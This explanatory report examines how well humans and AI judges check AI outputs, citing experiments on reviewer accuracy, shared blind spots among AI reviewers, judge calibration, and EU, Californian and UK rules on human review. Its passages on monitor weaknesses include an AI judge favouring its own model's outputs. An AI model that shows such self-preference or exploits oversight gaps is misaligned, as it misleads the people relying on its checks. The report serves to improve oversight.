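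Each of the 192 participants had one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 conversations, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. In 40, about a fifth of the 192, participants caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it from several angles. These participants checked the AI's work without knowing the subject, but catching contradictions doesn't work when a model is wrong and its wrong answers are consistent with each other.

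In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer written by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points would have led a non-expert to useful information.

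Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of the 39 people in the second round, who earned an extra $15 for nearly every question they got right. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. For example, an answer about a contract might explain four rules correctly and misapply the fifth. A reviewer who confirms the first four will feel more confident in the whole answer.

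Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation, since some questions were hard enough to mislead anyone. Ten other people did the same research with no AI answer to read, and they also averaged 73%. So there is no sign that seeing the AI's answer lowered accuracy, but twenty minutes of checking didn't raise it above the AI's own 75%. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and another two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to prove much, but these scores suggest that an organisation could gain more by finding the right person than by giving everyone an AI-written checklist.

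### AI judges as helpers

If people struggle to check an AI system, another AI system might do it for them. Some British business leaders already do this, according to a survey by the research firm GWI that Woollacott (2026) reports in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*. In the same survey, 56% of leaders said they had relied on AI for an important decision and later found that it had misled them or made a mistake.

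An AI judge can be a great help in finding specific errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had eleven systems review the papers. Nine were general models in various settings, and two were commercial reviewing tools.

| Reviewer | Planted errors caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Weakest system | 30 |
| Best system (GPT-5.5) | 71 |
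| All general models together | 91 |
| All eleven systems together | 93 |

GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper. All these models are now at least one generation old, and newer ones may catch more. No people took the test, so it doesn't show whether AI reviewers are better than human ones.

It also doesn't show how many false alarms they raise. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught an average of seven planted errors in each. Many of the other comments may have been right, since the original papers had flaws too, but nobody checked. An author would have to go through all the comments.

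The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the information about preregistration (a plan of the analysis published in advance) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that gave the result they wanted. A list of required content might have prompted the systems to flag the missing information, as it does with human reviewers, but Litvak didn't try one.

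These seven also show that AI judges share blind spots. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently of one another, the chance that all of them would miss a particular one would be the product of their miss rates:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × … × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

At that rate, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors between them. Some errors are harder than others for every system, probably because the systems learned from similar data in similar ways. Adding a second or third AI judge is worthwhile, but agreement among several is much weaker evidence than it looks.

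AI judges are less reliable about overall quality. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, the test with tasks from 44 occupations, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The gap is small partly because the experts often disagreed.

Research judgement seems to be harder still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They chose this task because much of the field can't be checked by experiment yet. For example, it often involves forecasting the risks of future systems.

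To produce the human labels, researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion they agreed only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time on the preferences they felt strongly about. Some disagreements had arisen because one researcher had misread a proposal. The final test used only the 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores, on which the estimated agreement was 77%.

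So these were the easier comparisons, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on only 60% of them. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, and almost all the models' scores were statistically hard to tell from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at the time on general tests of AI agents.

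Several things qualify this result. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and noted that the model couldn't search the web. Fable 5 also did better on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, scoring 69%. And the labels record which proposals researchers preferred, which may not be the ones that would lead to good research. Even so, an organisation that wants an AI judge to choose between strategies has little evidence that the judge would choose well.

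### Calibrating an AI judge

An AI judge's verdicts can depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to separate weak research proposals from sound ones and compared their verdicts with experts'. These are the results for one older open model, Llama 3.3 70B.

| Instructions | Weak proposals it caught | Sound proposals it wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 0% |
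| Harsher | 55.6% | 25.6% |

With the standard instructions, the judge approved nearly everything. Anyone who looked only at its approvals would have thought that the proposals were excellent.

The way to find this out is to calibrate the judge, which means running it on outputs that experts have already labelled and measuring its detection rate and false alarm rate. These also allow a correction to its counts:

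true share of faulty outputs = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the harsher judge flags 30% of a new batch of proposals, the estimated share of weak ones is (30% − 25.6%) / (55.6% − 25.6%), or about 15%. This correction holds only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new batch, so the organisation has to repeat the calibration when it changes the model, the instructions or the type of output. Calibration also needs labels that experts can agree on. A good way to get them is the method used for TASTE, in which experts score independently and then discuss.

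Calibration can also reveal self-preference, where an AI judge gives outputs from its own model or a closely related one higher marks than they deserve. Those outputs may actually be better, so the organisation has to compare the judge's marks with the experts' marks. If experts give each model's letters an average of 7 out of 10, but the judge gives its own model's letters 8 and the other's 7, the extra point is probably self-preference. A judge from a different developer avoids the most obvious form of this problem, but it may still share blind spots with the system it checks.

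### Should people still approve each output?

Some people conclude from this that human reviewers should only write standards and audit samples. Their best argument is the break-even calculation. Once an AI system makes fewer errors than its reviewers introduce, their changes make its outputs worse, but time they spend improving the standard can improve every later output.

Others insist that a person must still approve any output with serious consequences. They can point out that a system with a low average error rate may still lack some of the facts in a particular case. For example, a pharmacist may know that a patient started dialysis this morning, which isn't in the record yet. She can hold back an AI-calculated dose even if the software is far better than she is at calculating doses. An AI judge that read the same record would have approved the dose, and an audit next month would come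 too late to stop it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly an argument against rewriting outputs and the second is an argument for being able to stop them. Standards and audits are enough for outputs that a program can test, or whose errors do little harm and can be reversed. For a drug dose or a factory closure, a person should approve each output, with the power to reject it, question it or add missing facts. But if reviewers want to change the substance, they should have to give a reason that someone else can check, since the new version may be worse.

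Organisations can test whether their own reviewers' edits help, which neither Merali nor Sharma and colleagues measured directly. Suppose a hospital saves 100 AI-drafted letters before and after editing, and asks specialists to compare the two versions of each without telling them which is which. The specialists prefer the edited letter in 25 cases and the original in 45, and see no difference in 30. If editing made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time, so the edits probably make the letters worse overall. The hospital should then look at what the 25 improved letters have in common. If most of them gained a fact about the patient that the AI didn't have, reviewers should keep adding such facts and stop rewording the rest.

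## What do laws and professional rules require of a reviewer?

A hospital that tested its reviewers' edits in this way would be doing more than the main rules on human review require. The rules in the table cover who the reviewer is, what the reviewer can see and do, and who is responsible for mistakes, but none sets a detection rate that reviewers must reach.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the reviewer needs | Standard of correct output |
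|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but its duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Competence, training, authority and support | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Law, in application since May 2018 | Nothing specific in the article; regulators' guidelines add competence and authority | None |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Law since January 2026, but these duties start on 1 January 2027 | Ability to interpret the output, and authority to change the decision | None |
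| Supervision guidance for solicitors in England and Wales | Current version dates from 12 June 2026; it explains existing binding rules | Expertise in the work and time to supervise it | Accurate work that meets the client's needs |
| Guidance on AI in UK audits | Published 27 March 2026 | Competence to spot likely faults, sometimes as a specialist | Complete, accurate, consistent and fit for its use |

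### Which duties apply now

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

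The Act therefore does not yet require an employer that ranks job applicants with AI to appoint a trained person to oversee the ranking. Even after 2027, these duties will not cover most office uses. The European Commission once estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

California's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026). But businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that use, according to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), an announcement by the state's privacy agency, the CPPA.

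### When a decision counts as human

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. Article 22 allows these decisions in some cases, for example when the person explicitly consents. The organisation must then usually let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

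Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but it doesn't define what human involvement is enough to avoid the restriction. Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a bank can't escape the rule by having a clerk click "approve" on every refusal. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score, which covers a bank whose clerk makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score.

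Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025) lists the three parts of the test in California's regulations. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, review that output when making the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on their own analysis. The reviewer must also analyse other relevant information, according to the National Law Review.

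Suppose a recruiter has an hour to approve 200 rejections that an AI system recommends, or 18 seconds for each. The recruiter has been trained on what the scores mean and may overrule any rejection, but looks only at the name and the score. This review would probably fail both the Californian test and the European guidelines, because the recruiter never looks at the application. If the recruiter opened every application for 18 seconds, it is much less clear whether the review would pass, since neither text sets a minimum time.

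If a company's reviewer qualifies, the tool falls outside California's rules on automated decisions, and the company avoids the duties they impose. The agency's first plan, CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), was stricter. It also covered tools whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision, so it would have applied to many hiring tools even when a careful recruiter made the decision. One public commenter on a later draft argued that "automated decisionmaking" was a term from European law and meant decisions without human involvement. The final definition is close to that view.

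In California, a business can also avoid some of the consumer rights provisions by offering an appeal to a human reviewer after the decision. According to Mondaq's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*, this reviewer too needs the ability to interpret the output and the authority to change the decision.

### Competence, information, time and authority

Knowing how to interpret an output is a modest requirement, because a recruiter can know what a score of 62 means without knowing whether the candidate could do the job. The AI Act's requirement is broader but vaguer. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer (an organisation that uses a high-risk system) must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The text doesn't specify whether a hospital needs a radiologist or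 can use any doctor.

Professional regulators come closer to saying who is qualified to review. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, expects reviewers to be competent to identify the faults an output may have. In its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), it adds that audit and accounting expertise is enough for some tools, while others need a specialist. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, tells supervisors to consider whether they have the expertise to understand the work. Its binding rules also require a firm to have at least one supervisor who has practised as a lawyer for three years or more.

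The AI Act puts the main duty to inform overseers on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. Access to the original material is just as important, and the FRC covers it more concretely. For example, an auditor reviewing an AI summary may need to read the source document and confirm that the summary includes the key information.

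Of the things a reviewer needs, time gets the least attention, even though a reviewer can't use the others without it. The "necessary support" required by Article 26 of the AI Act may include time, but the article doesn't mention it. The SRA's *Effective supervision* does, and says firms should consider how many people each supervisor can handle and whether the supervisor has a caseload of their own. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports an example of supervision that the SRA would not regard as effective, in which a solicitor with a caseload supervised ten paralegals but reviewed their work only every few months.

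These passages were written for supervising people. The regulator revised the guidance in June 2026, after a Court of Appeal ruling on what unqualified staff may do in litigation, but added only a short passage on AI. It calls for "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" and leaves firms to decide what that means in practice. A sensible firm would apply the rest of the guidance to AI drafts too. For example, a supervisor who checks only a sample should include work that nobody asked them to look at.

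One of the SRA's fictional cases shows why. Six paralegals used a template based on a developer's standard lease to advise home buyers. The developer changed the lease, but the firm didn't update the template, and the paralegals didn't realise they had to read the leases as well. Their supervising partner looked only at the tricky questions they brought to her. The mistake went unnoticed for over five years, and the firm was fined £15,000. An AI system working from an old lease could make the same mistake, and a supervisor who waited for questions would miss it too.

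The AI Act, the Californian rules and the European guidelines share only one requirement, that the reviewer must have authority to overrule the machine. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, reviewers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the article generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border control.

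But a reviewer can't overrule an error they don't notice. This may be why Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they see two problems with it. First, the duty falls on the provider, although the deployer is responsible for some of the causes of automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether the recruiter gets 18 seconds or ten minutes. Second, the duty is hard to enforce, since proving that a reviewer was biased often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Awareness may not help much anyway, because the hiring and banking professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed discriminatory grades despite a warning.

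### Which rules define a correct output

A reviewer can meet all the requirements above and still have no written standard for judging outputs. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, the GDPR and California's test all cover the reviewer or the decision process, and leave the organisation to define a good output.

The FRC gives auditors the most to work with. It lists five faults to look for:

- hallucinations
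- omissions
- distortions of meaning or emphasis
- faulty reasoning
- inconsistencies, within the output or with earlier ones

It also says the reviewer should compare the output with their own understanding of the company, and suggests forming an independent view first in some cases. For example, an auditor might write their own list of risks before reviewing one written by AI. This standard is general, so a firm still has to specify what a particular summary or calculation must contain.

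Firms judge for themselves how much to review, and the FRC's two worked examples involve very different amounts of review. In the first, an AI tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, and the auditor must also read the minutes. The imaginary firm considered a more complex tool that might have made this unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough. In the second, a tool scores contracts for the risk that the company has recorded revenue wrongly, and auditors test those with high scores. Nobody checks the individual scores; the firm relies mainly on having tested the tool beforehand, and auditors watch for signs that it has missed risky contracts.

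The FRC made a similar choice for its own website. It used an AI tool to convert the guidance from PDF to a web page, and a notice at the top warns that no human has verified the result and refers readers to the PDF.

The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice of 17 August, sets the most specific standard for solicitors. They should be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a citation that others can verify, and advances the argument. This covers most of the citation checks described earlier, but doesn't explicitly include checking that a case is still good law. The notice followed 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). Solicitors who ignore the notice risk disciplinary action, as well as any court sanctions.

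### Do these duties protect people or excuse the system?

In his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that people mostly can't do what oversight rules expect of them, because they fail to notice an algorithm's bad advice or they override its good advice. The rules can therefore do harm. A government agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that official takes the blame for a system they didn't choose and couldn't correct.

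In Arizona in 2018, for example, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. There was some basis for blaming the operator, who had been looking at a phone, but US crash investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces.

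Defenders of the rules can reply that responsibility doesn't rest on the reviewer alone. The AI Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. In the SRA's fictional examples, the fines went to law firms, and its guidance allows action over a serious supervision failure even if no client suffered. Individual solicitors remain accountable for AI-assisted work, but they have professional independence and can refuse to sign. Someone who will have to answer for a decision also has a good reason to ask for more time or for the source documents. This is useful even if they catch only half of the errors, but much less so for a junior employee who would lose their job for slowing things down.

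The right to contest a decision has a different advantage, because it brings in somebody who knows the facts. Suppose an AI system refuses a loan because it confused the applicant with a bankrupt person of the same name. The bank's reviewer may find the bankruptcy in the file and see nothing wrong. The applicant would spot the mistake at once, provided the bank gives the reason. But the right to contest helps only with errors that hurt someone who finds out about them. People don't contest loans they should have been refused, and a rejected job applicant can't see that the system rejects women more often than men.

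Under both the GDPR and California's rules, adding a reviewer can remove the right to contest a decision. Once a person is meaningfully involved, the decision is no longer solely automated, so the right in Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies. In California, the rules on automated decisions no longer cover the tool. Other laws may still give the applicant a way to complain. But if reviewers miss as many errors as the experiments suggest, people need a way to contest reviewed decisions as much as automated ones. Green's criticism is therefore strongest where the law accepts a reviewer as a substitute for other protections, and weaker where it requires a reviewer in addition to them.

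### Proposals to test oversight

Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public or its representatives should then be able to examine that justification. He doesn't conclude that agencies should simply remove the human.

The opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the Act should require randomised trials of human oversight as part of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. It also argued that if a trial showed that overseers could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form. Article 14 as adopted requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it doesn't require a trial to show that they can.

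Technical standards could still fill some of this gap. Companies that follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that these standards refer to the latest research on automation bias. According to the European Parliament, only one standard, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, and the others were still in development.

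The provider would run a pre-sale trial with its own participants and workload, though, so the results may not hold for a deployer with less experienced staff and twice as many cases. The deployer would need to run at least a small test too.

Suppose a benefits office tests caseworkers on past applications for which it knows the right decision. It randomly assigns some caseworkers to decide alone and others to decide with an AI recommendation. The AI is right in 90% of cases. Caseworkers who see its recommendation decide correctly 92% of the time when the recommendation is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong.

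| Who decides | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 80% |
| Caseworkers with the AI | 0.90 × 92% + 0.10 × 50% = 87.8% |
| AI alone | 90% |

The office could truthfully report that its system with human oversight beats its old way of working, or that the caseworkers make the AI's decisions slightly worse overall, although they correct half of its errors. A law that required "effective" oversight to pass a trial would have to specify which comparison to use and how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment.

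The office should also look at groups of applicants separately. If the AI is right only 65% of the time for self-employed people, and the caseworkers respond to it the same way, they will decide 77.3% of those cases correctly. If they would get 80% right without the AI, the office should switch it off for self-employed applicants, even if the overall result looks good.
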